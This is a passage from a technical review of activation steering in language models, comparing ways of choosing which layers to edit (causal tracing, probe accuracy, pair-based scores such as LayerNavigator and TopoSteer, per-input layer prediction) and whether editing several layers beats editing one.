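Labiosa and colleagues conclude that the layers flagged by their diagnostics are the most damaging places for an adapter, but their restoration results support a weaker claim. Adapters in the early layers did harm in both models, and in Llama the window at layers 5 to 9 was the worst in this sweep. But in Phi-3.5 the early windows lowered performance by only about a point, while layers 10 to 14, just above the range where restoration worked best, lowered it by 5.3. When the researchers later retrained the adapters and included layers 10 to 14 in Llama, that window also did serious harm, lowering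 performance by 12.2 points.

Their explanation is that restoration differs from repair. Restoration supplies the exact clean state for one input, whereas an adapter must learn a correction that it applies to every input, including clean text, and a change in an early layer disturbs every later layer. The adapters in the earliest windows did disturb clean text the most, but those in the middle windows lowered accuracy more, so that disturbance can't be the only cause.

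Concept edits fall between the two. An additive edit, like an adapter, applies the same change to every input. A target-value edit adjusts to the input, but it uses only the probe's reading, not the state the model would have had if the concept's value had been different.

### The case for tracing

One defence of tracing is that it shows where hidden states carry a fact, which need not be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues make this point themselves, and still regard tracing as informative about how models recall facts. I think this is right, with the qualification from the example of A and B. A high tracing effect means that a state is enough to recover the answer when noise has damaged the rest, but the model may not depend on that state in an ordinary run.

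A more practical defence of tracing is that it can narrow the search for an edit layer. It has been fairly good at identifying broad regions of layers and the relevant tokens, despite the miss in DiffuGPT-m. But it may save little time. Hase and colleagues report that tracing their 652 facts took about twelve hours, while testing one editing method at eight layers took about eight. Tracing could compare even less favourably for concept edits, because each trial edit needs only a forward pass. Tracing a ten-token prompt through 28 layers takes 280 restoration runs, while testing five edit strengths on one token at each layer takes 140 runs and measures the edit's effect directly.

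One defence of causal tracing is that it may suit activation edits better than weight edits, since restoring a hidden state is itself an activation edit. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test, on music generation, in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*. They looked for the layers that control concepts such as tempo, mood and instruments. One model they tested, Ace-Step, has 24 layers that read the text prompt. They gave one of these layers a prompt with the concept and the others a prompt with an alternative, such as a trumpet instead of a violin. Layers 7 and 8 had most of the effect on the music.

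They then compared steering at those two layers with steering at all 24. Their score measures how much the concept changes for a given amount of change to the rest of the audio. Restricting mean-difference vectors to the two layers raised the score by 39% or 40%, depending on which model judged the match to the concept. Steering the other 22 layers did little. But for a method that trains small changes to the weights, the same restriction lowered the score by 21% or 25%.

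The defence predicts this pattern, but the pattern may not carry over to language models. Ace-Step takes in text at many depths, so the experiment may have found where the model reads the concept from the prompt, whereas a language model takes in its text only before its first layer. Unlike noise-based tracing, the method gives one layer the new concept while the others still receive the old one. This probably helps, because a layer then scores well only if it can prevail over competing information, as an edit must.

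Results from language models are less encouraging. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) tried to forecast the effects of steering for individual facts, directions and layers. Information about where a fact was located improved the forecasts little, while the response to a weak trial edit predicted the effects of stronger edits far better. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined function vectors. On tasks where these failed, such as reversing a word, copying hidden states between runs recovered nothing at any layer in five of the six models. But an instruction-tuned Gemma model had lower recovery than the Llama models and responded better to steering.

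Some researchers keep causal tracing's measure, the indirect effect, but replace the restoration with the edit they intend to make. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sweeps the layers, adding a steering direction at each one and calculating a normalised indirect effect, and uses the results to choose where to steer.

### A test with probe-based edits

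None of these studies made target-value edits through a probe, so whether tracing can guide such edits remains open. An experiment could use prompts about a traveller in Italy that end just before the name of the currency. Causal tracing with noise on the word "Italy" would measure an effect for each layer. A probe-based edit at the same token would then change the country to Japan, one layer at a time, and the experiment would measure how much the logit of "yen" rises relative to that of "euro". The edits should be weak enough that many of them fail, to avoid the ceiling in the ROME results.

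Repeating Hase and colleagues' regressions on these edits would show whether tracing predicts edit success on individual prompts. Running ROME on the same prompts would test whether tracing is a better guide to activation edits than to weight edits. If it is, adding tracing results should improve the predictions clearly more for the probe-based edits than for ROME.

To test whether tracing can narrow the search, an experimenter could use the average tracing profile on half the prompts to choose one layer. They could then use the other half to compare edits at that layer with edits at a layer chosen by a sweep and at a fixed layer at 40% of depth. Tracing would be worth running only if edits at its layer worked nearly as well as those at the sweep's layer and clearly better than those at the fixed layer.

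Further runs should copy the whole hidden state from a matching prompt about Japan into the prompt about Italy, at the same token and layer. If these swaps predict the results of the probe-based edits and noise-based tracing does not, the noise is probably the problem. If a swap changes the answer to "yen" at a layer where the probe-based edit fails, that layer can control the answer, and the problem is in the edit.

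## Predicting the layer without trying every one

A full sweep can take a hundred runs or more for each concept, and causal tracing may take as long. A faster approach is to calculate a score for every layer from hidden states already collected, such as those used to build the steering vector, and edit the layer with the highest score.

### Choosing by probe accuracy

The simplest rule is to edit where a probe is most accurate. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) does this, ranking the layers by probe accuracy and steering at the top few. The rule is reasonable in that a layer where no probe can find the concept contains little for an edit to change. But in the split f(x) = g(h(x)), probe accuracy depends only on h, the layers before the edit, while the edit's effect depends on g, the layers after it. Earlier experiments showed that a probe can be accurate on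 a copy of the concept that g doesn't use, or in the last layers, where g has little computation left.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang et al., 2026) tested the rule on three models that accept text, audio and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on emotion in sound and pictures transferred best to text at layer 27, the last of the 28 layers (counting from zero). Adding a joy vector there raised the probability of joy that a separate classifier assigned to the model's writing by only 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. An edit of the same relative size at layer 18 raised it by 0.15, although with 30 prompts the 95% confidence interval just included zero. The paper's headline 26-fold gap compares layer 27 alone with an edit at four earlier layers together, so it mixes the effect of position with the effect of editing more layers.

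Across the three models, the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100% of depth, and the best layer for steering from 48% to 74%. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the best layer for probing came earlier than the best layer for steering, so a simple correction, such as editing a few layers before the best probing layer, would fail there.

Probe accuracy sometimes predicts which layer is best to steer. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) compared probe accuracy with the benefit of steering at each layer of two speech models. For speaker age in HuBERT, the rank correlation between the two was 0.64, and they peaked at neighboring layers, 13 for probe accuracy and 12 for steering. For speaker sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 while the benefit of steering peaked at layer 23. An experimenter who has only the probe results cannot tell which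 case applies.

Probe accuracy can also vary too little between layers to pick one out, as in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, found a similar plateau in the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B, using a probe that predicted, before the model wrote anything, whether the model would carry out an awkward request or ask a clarifying question. The probe's accuracy stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76.

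Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 so that half the network would come after the edit. Without an edit, the model asked for clarification on 40% of 50 test prompts. The strongest additive edits, which had about the same magnitude as the hidden state, moved that share to 0% in one direction and 86% in the other. Choosing an early layer on the plateau is a sensible refinement of the rule, but Jalal-Kamali steered at only one layer, so a later one might have worked as well. The refinement also doesn't guarantee that an edit will work. The happiness edit in *Stories in Space* faded within a few layers, even though it was made at a layer where the probes were close to their best.

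### Three scores based on pairs of examples

A steering vector v built from pairs of prompts is the mean of the differences δᵢ between the two hidden states in each pair i. Three recent scores use the δᵢ to compare layers before any edit.

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, add two quantities:

score = D + C

The first, discriminability, is the share of the variation along v that comes from the gap between the two classes rather than the spread within them. It is similar to probe accuracy. The second, consistency, is the average cosine similarity between v and the individual differences. Each is at most 1.

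*When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses only how closely the differences agree in direction. Its score, *prompt-boundary alignment*, is the average cosine similarity over every pair of differences, with hidden states taken at the last token of the prompt. With 500 differences per concept, that is 124,750 pairs at each layer. When a layer has many differences, all of the same length, alignment is approximately C².

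*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks a layer higher when its hidden-state differences vary more from pair to pair. It first rescales each coordinate of the hidden states to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then treats the differences as points in space and joins them all into a single tree, using the straight lines between points that give the smallest total length (a *minimum spanning tree*). That length is the layer's score.

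A tiny example shows how far these scores can disagree. Suppose two layers have two-dimensional hidden states and the experimenter has two pairs of prompts. Each arrow goes from the state without the concept to the state with it:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | (−1, 1) → (1, 1) | (−1, −1) → (1, −1) | (2, 0) and (2, 0) |
| Layer B | (−1, 1) → (1, −1) | (−1, −1) → (1, 1) | (2, −2) and (2, 2) |

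Both layers contain the same four points with the same labels, so a probe would do equally well at either. The steering vector is (2, 0) in both cases, and D is 1 because the first coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The coordinates already have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so TopoSteer's rescaling changes nothing. Only the pairing differs:

| Score | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
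| LayerNavigator | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0.71 = 1.71 |
| Prompt-boundary alignment | 1 | 0 |
| TopoSteer | 0 | 4 |

TopoSteer ranks layer B first, even though layer A looks better for an additive edit. Adding (2, 0) at layer A turns each state without the concept into exactly its partner, while the same edit at layer B lands 2 units away from the partner each time.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the extent of the differences matters because mean-difference steering averages them, and that the other scores overlook it. They also prove that TopoSteer and discriminability can rank layers in opposite orders. Hold the class means and the rescaling fixed, and multiply the variation around the means by σ. The tree's length then grows in proportion to σ, while discriminability becomes

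D = B / (B + σ²W)

where B is the scatter between the classes and W the scatter within them at σ = 1. With B = W = 1, doubling σ doubles the tree and cuts D from 0.5 to 0.2.

The proof shows that the scores disagree, but not that a longer tree marks a better layer, so the case for TopoSteer has to come from experiments. A longer tree may not mark a better layer, because adding the same vector to every difference moves the whole tree without changing its length, which means the score does not directly account for the steering vector. Class separation does affect the score through the rescaling, but it lowers it.

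### How well the scores choose

Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores on six persona tasks, such as conscientiousness, in two Llama 3 models and three Qwen2.5 models. They used about 700 pairs of examples per task to build vectors and score layers, and 100 other questions for testing. All edits had a strength of 1. These are the average probabilities, in percent, of the answer that matches the persona when the edit is at a single layer:

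| Model | No edit | Random layer | D alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3B | 66.73 | 70.46 | 72.79 | 73.79 | 72.79 | 72.79 |
| Llama-8B | 77.62 | 80.04 | 79.73 | 81.26 | 83.44 | 82.70 |
| Qwen-3B | 64.26 | 63.88 | 61.12 | 64.30 | 64.86 | 71.77 |
| Qwen-7B | 85.24 | 85.58 | 85.91 | 85.60 | 85.84 | 85.72 |
| Qwen-32B | 82.68 | 83.10 | 82.78 | 83.42 | 83.24 | 83.23 |

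The last column is a variant that scales every difference to length 1 before building the tree, so that only directions count.

On Llama-8B, TopoSteer gained 5.8 points over no edit, LayerNavigator 3.6 and a random layer 2.4. The methods differed most on Qwen-3B, where their results ranged from 61.12 to 71.77. On Qwen-7B they nearly tied, and the best gained less than a point. Choosing layers only by discriminability, or how well they separate the classes, averaged slightly less than choosing at random over the five models (76.5 against 76.6), and on Qwen-3B it led to layers where the edit worsened the results. This is further evidence against choosing layers that way.

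LayerNavigator averaged 77.7, TopoSteer 78.0 and the unit-length variant 79.2. The variant's lead comes entirely from Qwen-3B, and without that model the three averages are within about 0.3 points of one another.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave each method a budget of two or three layers, and edited them in two ways. The simultaneous protocol picks all the layers at once, using scores from the unedited model. The paper reports that TopoSteer beat LayerNavigator in 10 of 15 comparisons across the three budgets and five models, but that count fits only the unit-length variant. The plain version won 7, tied 1 and lost 7. It beat random layers in 12 of 15 comparisons, and LayerNavigator beat them in 13.

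The variant again had its largest lead on Qwen-3B, 79.71 to 66.20 with three layers. For conscientiousness, LayerNavigator chose layers 21 to 23 and scored 51.58, while the variant chose layers 33 to 35 and scored 84.86. Those later layers are at the very end of the network, so a search confined to the middle layers would have missed them.

In the sequential protocol, the researchers make one edit, run the examples through the edited model, and recalculate the vectors and scores before choosing the next layer. This lowered plain TopoSteer's result in 8 of 10 cases and raised LayerNavigator's in 6 of 10, mostly by small amounts, although it seems that recalculating should help because the first edit changes the hidden states that later layers receive.

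Robertson and colleagues use their score to shorten the search for a layer rather than replace it. They steered three models toward 20 concepts each, giving an automatic optimiser 50 trials to find a good combination of layer and strength. Then they repeated the search using only the 15 layers with the highest alignment. The average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best result fell by about 40%, from 13.7 to 8.2, and the best result hardly changed.

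Any smaller search would provide some of that saving. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 layers, so the top 15 are more than half the network, and a fixed block of 15 middle layers would be a natural alternative to compare against. Restricting the search also noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by 10.8 points out of 100 in the worst case. In most of these cases, alignment varied across the layers differently at the end of the prompt than in the response. An experimenter can check for this beforehand and search more layers if necessary.

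### Where a prompt has its influence

Instructing the model to behave as desired gives another clue about which layer to edit. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how much each layer contributes to the effect of an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They fed a layer the hidden states from a run with the instruction, but replaced the states at the instruction tokens with states from a run without it. The layer's local contribution is the resulting change in its output at the response tokens.

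They did this for three traits in three models and compared the profiles with the layers chosen for single-layer steering. In 8 of the 9 cases, the chosen layer was the last one with a high local contribution or the one immediately after it. The chosen layer therefore usually falls where the prompt's strong influence ends rather than where it peaks.

A plausible reason is that by that layer, the response tokens have taken in most of the information they will get from the instruction, so a single edit can replace the accumulated effect, and enough layers remain to act on it. An earlier edit would also have to replace what the instruction would normally add in later layers.

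The nine cases are not fully independent, because the profiles for the three traits were very similar within each model. Heyman and Vandeputte also chose the steering layer for Llama-3.2-3B themselves, because the earlier study that supplied the other layers did not cover that model. And the rule came from looking at layers that were already known. A much better test would be to use the rule to choose the layer for a new model, then run a sweep to check the choice.

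### A different best layer for each input

These methods all choose one layer per concept. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) argues that the best layer can also depend on the input, and begins with a small model built to show this.

The model has four possible inputs, t₁ to t₄, and its hidden state is a pair of numbers. Layer 2 sets any negative number to zero and leaves the rest alone. A final layer turns the result, (a, b), into four logits, and a formula turns those logits into a score for the desired behaviour. Worked through, the formula comes to

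score = 2a − 1 + p(b)

where p(b) falls steadily from 0 to −3 as b goes from 0 to 4, stays at −3 until b reaches 12, and then rises by 0.75 per unit.

The steering vectors are ordinary mean differences. The positive examples are t₁ and t₂ in equal shares, and the negative ones are t₃ three-quarters of the time and t₄ otherwise. At layer 1, the two means are (1, −8) and (0, −2), which gives the vector (1, −6). At layer 2, they are (1, 8) and (0, 4), which gives (1, 4). Adding each vector at its own layer has these effects on the score:

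| Input | State at layer 1 | No edit | Edit at layer 1 | Edit at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | (1, −32) | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| t₂ | (1, 16) | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| t₃ | (0, −8) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| t₄ | (0, 16) | −1 | −2 | 4 |

The edit at layer 1 helps t₁ and t₃ but harms t₂ and t₄, and the edit at layer 2 does the reverse. For t₁ and t₃, the second number is already negative at layer 1, so layer 2 discards the −6 and keeps only the useful +1. The edit at layer 2 raises b from 0 to 4, where the penalty is largest. For t₂ and t₄, the edit at layer 1 lowers b from 16 to 10, into the penalised range, and the edit at layer 2 raises it to 20, beyond that range. The average score over the four inputs is 0 without an edit, 0.5 with the edit at layer 1, 2 with the edit at layer 2, and 3.5 when each input is edited at its better layer.

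This proves only that such a case can exist. The case relies on a behaviour score that falls and then rises as b grows. If the score changed linearly with a and b, the same layer would be best for all four inputs.

To see how much real models vary, Gadgil and colleagues used 13 sets of 1,000 two-option questions about behaviours such as narcissism and willingness to accept a new goal. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the log-probability of the desired answer minus that of the other, and fitted a line to this difference against strength. The question's *steerability* is the slope of that line, or how much the difference changes per unit of strength. A negative slope means that increasing the strength shifts the model towards the other answer.

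They compared the best fixed layer for each behaviour with an *oracle*, which uses whichever layer turned out best for each question. The oracle raised average steerability by 55% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 86% in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

Much of that gain may be luck, as when a sweep reports its best layer's score on the same data used to choose that layer. The oracle makes such a choice for every question, taking the highest of 32 or 40 values. Suppose every layer in Llama had the same average steerability, 1.26, and quirks of wording shifted each question's value independently at each layer, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The highest of 32 such values would average about 1.94, a gain of 54%, even though no layer suited any kind of question better than another. Real layers are neither equally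 good nor independent, so this isn't an estimate of the true share of luck, but it shows that the oracle's gain alone isn't enough to conclude that different questions need different layers. Choosing the layer on one wording of a question and measuring steerability on another would help separate luck from a real benefit.

A fairer measure comes from predicting the layer for questions that played no part in the choice. Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network for each behaviour to predict the best layer from a numerical summary of the prompt, made by a separate text model. They trained it on 40% of the questions and tested it on half of them. The results for ordinary mean-difference vectors were:

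| Model | Steerability, fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Share steered the right way, fixed | Share steered the right way, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1.259 | 1.502 | 75.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat | 1.493 | 1.675 | 83.3% | 85.4% |

The gains in steerability are 19% and 12%, roughly a third and a seventh of the oracle's gains, which is good evidence that some of the variation between inputs is real. The predictor still helped when the researchers added an instruction for or against the behaviour to the prompts, although it was not trained on any of those prompts.

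The predictor doesn't have to find the best layer for each question, because the second- and third-best layers also beat the fixed layer on average, though the fourth-best did not. In the newer Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the predicted layers raised steerability from 0.229 to 0.985. The fixed layer had steered only 52% of questions in the right direction there, which left far more room for improvement.

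The method still requires a sweep, because its training labels come from trying every layer on every training question. It saves work on new inputs for a behaviour that someone has already swept, but not on a new behaviour.

Using more than one predicted layer had mixed results. Gadgil and colleagues edited the two or three layers that the predictor ranked highest, starting with the earliest. They tried this with mean-difference vectors and with vectors that a second small network tailored to each input. Average steerability on the two-option questions was:

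| Model and vector | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, mean difference | 1.502 | 1.746 | 1.611 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, tailored | 2.363 | 1.192 | 1.062 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, mean difference | 1.675 | 2.094 | 2.061 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, tailored | 2.071 | 1.146 | 1.029 |

Adding a second layer made the mean-difference vectors more effective, and adding a third reversed some of that gain. The tailored vectors lost about half their effect with a second layer. On longer answers about safety, however, the tailored vectors improved with each added layer, from 0.328 to 0.806 to 1.494 in Llama, while the mean-difference vectors scored 0.857 with one layer, 0.526 with two and 0.641 with three. The tailored vectors' gains on this test count against the idea that one tailored vector already supplies the whole change an input needs and a second overshoots.

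Nguyen and colleagues compared TopoSteer with a later method of this kind, W2S-Multi, which learns from trial edits how to choose several layers for each input. W2S-Multi averaged 81.25 across the five models and budgets of one to three layers, while plain TopoSteer averaged 78.90. The trial edits nearly doubled the average running time for all six tasks, from 8.4 minutes with TopoSteer to 15.9 with W2S-Multi.

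## Comparisons of editing one layer and several

Editing several layers might solve two problems with editing only one. Later blocks can write the old value back, as they did with the disc in Othello-GPT. A network may also build and use a concept over many layers, so that no single layer comes after the concept is fully built and before it is first used.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* suggests that, in transformers generally, a probe at one layer may be enough to read a concept, while changing it effectively may take edits at several layers. This is because layers share the residual stream, and several of them may write to the same representation and read from it. The paper offers this as a plausible complication and doesn't test it.

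### Linear Othello edits at every layer

The edits in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* covered all eight layers of Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues' linear probes had done badly because they classified each disc as black or white. The model instead represents each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent. Linear probes using those labels classified the squares with 90.9% accuracy at the earliest layer and up to 99.6% near the end.

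To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, the researchers added a multiple of a linear probe's "mine" direction to the hidden state at every layer. This lowered the mean error over 1,000 positions from 2.723 to 0.10, close to the 0.12 that Li and colleagues reached with repeated gradient edits. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc lowered the error from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for gradient edits.

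The argument for editing several layers fits Othello-GPT well, because the model seems to keep computing the board state deep into the network. In the second half of a game, it often computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board correctly. It must be using either an unfinished board or a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board. Editing every layer also worked in these later positions, with an error of 0.112, compared with 1.988 without edits.

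The edits may not have needed to cover several layers. Edits at too few layers failed, as described earlier, but each extra layer also added another vector. If each vector's strength stayed the same, the total edit grew with the number of layers, so one larger edit at a well-chosen layer might have worked.

### Three procedures and the problem of overshoot

There are three main ways to edit several layers:

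1. Add each layer's own steering vector in the same forward pass, using vectors calculated from the unedited model.
2. Edit the layers in order. After each edit, run the training examples through the edited model and calculate the next layer's vector from the new hidden states.
3. Train a probe for each chosen layer, and at each one move the hidden state until the probe reads the target. Li and colleagues' repeated edits were of this kind.

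Suppose a concept's value must rise by 4 and would stay constant without an edit. The network removes 40% of any deviation between one edit and the next. With the third procedure, the first reset adds 4. Only 2.4 of that remains at the second chosen layer, so the second reset adds 1.6. The same happens at the third chosen layer, and the value ends 4 higher, as intended.

Three additions of 4 overshoot. The deviation is 4 after the first, 2.4 + 4 = 6.4 after the second and 3.84 + 4 = 7.84 after the third. The table compares these with some alternatives, giving the deviation just after each chosen layer:

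| Edit | First layer | Second layer | Third layer | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three resets | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.2 |
| Three additions of 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.84 | 12 |
| Three additions of 2.04 | 2.04 | 3.27 | 4 | 6.12 |
| One addition of 4 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.44 | 4 |
| One addition of 11.1 | 11.1 | 6.67 | 4 | 11.1 |

Smaller additions can reach the target by the third layer, but the experimenter has to know the rate of attenuation, and the layers in between receive a value that is too low. One large early addition gives those layers a value that is too high. Only the resets hold the concept at its target throughout. The size of each reset also adjusts automatically. If the network did not change the deviation, the second and third resets would add nothing, while three additions of 4 would reach 12.

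However, resets depend on a good probe at every chosen layer. If the probes detect a copy of the concept that the network doesn't use, resetting that copy at several layers will work no better than resetting it at one.

Recalculating the vectors, as in the second procedure, may do less to prevent overshoot than expected. If the first edit adds the same vector to examples with and without the concept, both groups move by the same amount, so to a first approximation the difference between their means at the next layer is still 4. The recalculated vector is then as long as the old one, and three additions still end at 7.84. Recalculation helps if the first edit applies only to the examples without the concept, because the next vector then covers only the remaining gap of 1.6. This could be one reason recalculating vectors usually failed to improve TopoSteer's results.

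### Twelve layers against layer 20

Training all the vectors together is another way to fit each one to the others. Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *PIVOT* so that teachers could choose among seven moves for a language model acting as a tutor, such as giving a hint, asking a student to justify a step, or stating the answer. For each move, they trained 12 vectors in Qwen3.5-9B, one at every other layer from 6 to 28.

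In each round of training, the model writes replies with the current vectors added, and a second language model labels the move in each reply. Let y⁺ be a reply with the intended move and y⁻ a reply with a different one. Training adjusts the vectors to increase

Δ = log [π_V(y⁺) / π_V(y⁻)] − log [π₀(y⁺) / π₀(y⁻)]

where π_V gives the probability of a reply in the edited model and π₀ its probability in the unedited one. A penalty on the vectors' squared lengths keeps them from growing too large. At a strength of 1.5, the edits produced the intended move in 81% to 89% of replies, depending on the dataset.

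To test whether editing several layers worked better than editing one, Fawzi and colleagues also edited layer 20 alone. They scaled this edit to match the combined size of the edits to 12 layers at strength 1.5. On 30 conversations, the 12-layer edit produced the intended move more often for all seven moves (p < 0.001 for each after correction for multiple tests).

This is a controlled comparison, but layer 20 was the only single layer they tried, and their other experiments suggest that it was a poor choice. They removed four of the 12 vectors at a time:

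- Without layers 6 to 12, success fell on six of the seven moves.
- Without layers 14 to 20, it fell on three.
- Without layers 22 to 28, it fell on none and rose on one.

They also trained vectors at only four layers at a time. Vectors at layers 6 to 12 performed comparably to the full set on several moves, while those at layers 22 to 28 did much worse on most. An edit at layer 8 or 10 might therefore have been a stronger single-layer comparison than the one at layer 20.

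Matching the total size of the edits may have put the single edit at a further disadvantage, because it concentrates the whole change in one hidden state. Even the 12-layer edits damaged fluency sharply at strengths above 2. The best strength for layer 20 could be well below the matched one, but Fawzi and colleagues compared the edits only at the matched strength. They compared only how often the intended move appeared, so any difference in fluency would not show. The experiment shows that 12 jointly trained vectors beat one large edit at layer 20, but it doesn't establish whether they beat the best single-layer edit.

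### One to 32 layers

Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, varied the number of layers they edited. They used mean-difference vectors in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B, and tested both models on 100 yes-or-no questions for each of six traits, such as conscientiousness. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the trait.

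The paper compared several ways of choosing the layers. One fixed set contained the layers with the largest average effects on the test questions when edited individually, so this selection used the correct answers. Another fixed set came from LayerNavigator's scores. The paper's own method, W2S-Multi, uses a small network to rank the layers separately for each question, based on a numerical summary of the prompt.

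These are the average probabilities of the correct answer in Llama over the six traits, in percent, when every chosen layer receives its full vector:

| Layers edited | Fixed set, chosen using test answers | Fixed set, LayerNavigator | Layers predicted per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 85.3 | 81.2 | 87.0 |
| 2 | 86.4 | 84.9 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 81.9 | 86.4 | 94.2 |

The first fixed set scored 73.6 with four layers and 66.6 with five, the latter well below the unedited model's score. Editing all 32 layers lowered the average to 51.3. Adding layers therefore raised scores when the layers suited the question, but soon lowered them when the same layers were edited for every question.

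The effects were smaller in Aya, which already gave the correct answer an average probability of 86.8%. Editing three predicted layers raised this to 90.0%, and editing all 32 layers changed it by no more than 1.2 points for any trait. Nelwan and Wicaksono found that Aya's steering vectors were generally much weaker, which made the model harder to steer and to damage.

Whether editing three layers worked better than editing all 32 varied by question. For one question about Christianity, editing layers 11 to 13 of Llama raised the probability of the correct answer, "no", from 15% to 73%, while editing all 32 layers lowered it to 7%. For a question about having an impact on the world, editing layers 14 to 16 raised the probability of the correct answer, "yes", from nearly zero to 53%, while editing all 32 layers raised it to 100%.

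Editing all 32 layers may have made the model answer yes to every question, which would explain both results. For five of the six traits, the average probability of the correct answer after this edit was between 50.0% and 50.5%, as would happen if the model always answered yes and half the correct answers were yes. Nelwan and Wicaksono also suspect that the vectors partly encode the answer word as well as the trait. If the edit always produces a yes, its success on the second question is poor evidence for editing every layer, because the model would have answered yes whether or not that was correct.

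The fixed sets show a milder form of the same problem. Over 2,400 tests, covering both models and two strength settings, Nelwan and Wicaksono counted the wrong answers that the first fixed set corrected and the right answers that it spoiled:

| Layers edited | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 140 | 12 |
| 2 | 201 | 35 |
| 3 | 223 | 96 |
| 4 | 227 | 189 |
| 5 | 228 | 249 |

After the second layer there was little left to gain, but the damage kept growing.

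Choosing layers for each question avoids most of this damage, but part of its advantage over fixed layers comes from choosing whether to push the model toward yes or no. Nelwan and Wicaksono searched all 4,960 sets of three layers for the best one for each question. On questions about impact, these sets raised Llama's probability of the correct answer by 33.0 points. The gain was still 30.0 points when they used the best set for a different question with the same correct answer, but only 13.0 when they used the best set for a question with the opposite answer.

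A simple classifier could predict the correct answer from the same summary of the prompt at least 89% of the time. Some of W2S-Multi's success may therefore come from predicting the right answer and picking layers that push the model toward it. This weakens the results as evidence that different questions need edits at different depths, though the method may still be useful.

The search also showed that a third edit was often unnecessary. It had to pick three layers, but on questions with room for improvement, 33% of the best sets in Llama and 61% in Aya included one of the first three layers, where an edit did almost nothing. These sets in effect edited only two layers. When the third layer was active, editing it added 8.0 points in Llama and 7.3 in Aya.

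Nelwan and Wicaksono therefore added a rule that edits one more layer at a time and stops when the benefit levels off. It edited an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya. Compared with always editing three layers in Llama, its gain was 0.6 points smaller, but it damaged fluency less. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose by an average of 5.6 instead of 9.4, and most of that difference came from one trait.

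### More layers or a larger edit

When every chosen layer receives its full vector, the total edit grows with the number of layers, K. To control for this, Nelwan and Wicaksono repeated the tests with each vector multiplied by 1/√K. Editing all 32 layers of Llama then raised the average probability of the correct answer to 86.8%, whereas the same edit at full strength had lowered it to 51.3%. The scaled edit did slightly better than the best fixed single layer at full strength (85.3%) but increased perplexity more.

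Weaker vectors also prevented the worst damage to fluency. On questions about wanting to create allies, editing the first fixed set's three layers raised Llama's perplexity by 160 at full strength and by 7 at the reduced strength. The layers and vectors were the same in both cases, so the difference came from strength, though Nelwan and Wicaksono argue that an edit's direction matters more than its magnitude.

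Multiplying by 1/√K doesn't fully equalise the edits. If the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, their sum has length √K, and the factor brings it back to 1. But vectors from Llama's middle layers point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.65. Three such vectors have a sum of length

√(3 + 6 × 0.65) = 2.63

Dividing by √3 leaves 1.52, so before later blocks respond, the three-layer edit still adds about 50% more to the residual stream than a single-layer edit.

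The larger total edit could account for much of the benefit of editing extra layers. In Llama, editing one predicted layer raised the probability of the correct answer by 9.4 points, and editing three raised it by 16.7. The reduced strength cuts the three-layer gain by about a quarter, to roughly 12.5 points. That is about a third more than the one-layer gain, from an edit about 50% larger. The calculation is rough because it treats all the vectors as equally long and a probability doesn't rise in proportion to an edit's size. Still, it leaves little of the gain that only spreading the edit across layers could explain.

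The size match in PIVOT has a similar weakness. Twelve vectors of length 1 have a combined size of 12 if that means the sum of their lengths, or about 3.5 if it means the square root of the sum of their squared lengths. If the vectors are nearly parallel, they add almost 12 to the stream, so a single edit of size 3.5 would be less than a third as large. If they are at right angles, they add only about 3.5, so a single edit of size 12 would be more than three times too large. A fair match has to account for the vectors' directions as well as their lengths.

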